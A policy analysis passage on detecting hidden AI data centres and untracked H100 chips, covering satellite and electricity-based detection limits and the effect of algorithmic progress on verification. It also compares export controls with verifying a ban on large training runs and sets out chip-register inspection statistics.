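Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling equipment usually found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. Data centres below 5 to 10 megawatts can't be spotted this way, because cooling towers are not economical at that scale.

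The evidence for a detection limit of 10 megawatts is thin. It comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies with sharper images may be able to detect smaller sites.

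Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could come from a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a large hospital rather than a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. Inspectors could visit that many buildings within a year or two. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

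This assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A government could generate electricity on site, so that no utility had a record, or put the chips inside a large factory, where cooling towers would look normal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they admit they have not studied concealment in much depth.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding the largest sites. They point out that burying a power line takes a long time and that the digging would be visible to satellites. They would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Builders, technicians and researchers would also know about a secret site, and one of them might reveal it.

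Detecting clusters of 100 to 1,000 H100s would depend mainly on records and inspections. These would work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but much less well if the government were hiding them, because it would control the police, the records and access to the buildings.

### Why the tolerable error may shrink every year

Scher and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. The number of chips that inspectors can afford to miss then falls just as quickly:

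Tolerable number after *t* years = tolerable number today ÷ 3^*t*

If algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Satellites could easily see such a project today but would probably miss it in three years. To keep pace, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would have to fall below a single chip in about two and a half years, or in about a year and a half if algorithms improved by a factor of six each year.

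Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Inspectors would have little warning of another such jump, especially if a secret project made the discovery. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs, because their cap on chips would not work for long without those restrictions.

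The problem is worse if training is spread across several sites, the risk that led Scher and Thiergart to favour tracking chips. They think sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, but each site would use only about 5 megawatts, below the level at which satellite searches are known to work. A country could then hide more computing power than would fit in the largest building that satellites can miss.

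Hidden chips wear out, but probably more slowly than algorithms improve. Suppose a country hides 100,000 H100s and loses 10% of them each year, leaving about 73,000 after three years. If its researchers have kept up with better algorithms, those chips could do as much as nearly 2 million could at the start. Chips missing from today's records could therefore become more dangerous for several years before they became harmless.

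### Why large stocks still matter

Better algorithms also help a secret project's competitors, and a competitor with 100 times as many chips can still train a larger model or run far more copies of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues more broadly that computing power is the main driver of AI performance, and that governments should guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium.

Algorithms become three times as efficient every year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that computing power matters most. But even if algorithms matter more, a large stock of chips is an advantage as long as extra chips keep improving the results. The three American companies in Epoch AI's estimate would hardly have bought or rented millions of H100-equivalents if a few thousand were just as good.

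This is a strong argument for export controls, because the United States mainly wants to stay ahead of China. If both countries' algorithms improve at the same rate, a million missing chips matter less to the competition as the world's stock grows. The argument does not help with a ban on dangerous AI. If 10,000 chips are enough to build a model that could cause a catastrophe, it makes no difference that somebody else has 10 million. Scher and colleagues make this point about old chips, writing that risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips".

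### Slowing a rival compared with verifying a ban

How much error an export control can tolerate depends on how far ahead the government imposing it wants to stay. The five large American companies own about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, and China's official purchases come to 1.12 million. If Washington wanted to limit China to a fifth of what those five companies own, or about 2.9 million, China could have more than 1.7 million uncounted H100-equivalents and still be within the limit. The median smuggling estimate is less than half of that.

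If the target were a tenth, the allowance would be only about 300,000, and smuggling alone would probably have exceeded it already. The uncertainty about Huawei's output could also matter at that level. Export controls can therefore tolerate many missing chips only if the government is satisfied with a moderate lead. They could tolerate far fewer if China could put most of its missing chips into one project.

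A ban on large training runs leaves much less room. The table below uses the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, and gives the number of hidden H100s that could reach each proposed limit within a year. The last column gives the number of chips that inspectors would have to select at random from a complete register of 20.2 million, and then locate, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones:

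| Limit on a training run | Hidden H100s needed | Share of world stock | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 32,000 | 0.2% | 1,900 |
| 10^25 operations | 320 | 0.002% | 190,000 |
| 10^24 operations | 32 | 0.0002% | 1.8 million |

At DeepSeek's efficiency, a project would need about three times as many chips, and inspectors would need about a third as many checks. A count with a 1% error would still be too inaccurate for any of the three limits. Verifying the highest limit looks feasible once a good register exists, because 1,900 checks is a modest number for an international inspectorate. Verifying the lowest limit would mean checking a large share of the world's chips, and one missing chip could easily be an innocent mistake.

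Random checks also cannot find a chip that nobody registered. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census based on chipmakers' records. They expect it could reduce the uncounted computing power to about the level available from other minor sources, such as consumer graphics chips. A tracking system could reasonably tolerate that gap, because finding the last few thousand AI chips would achieve little if a cheat could get the same computing power from gaming computers.

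Chip tracking would work less well for the strictest proposals. If a few dozen H100s are enough to exceed the limit, a few hundred gaming computers might be too, and inspectors could not realistically register every gaming computer in the world. A government that wanted a limit that low would have to depend mainly on informants, intelligence agencies and restrictions on research.
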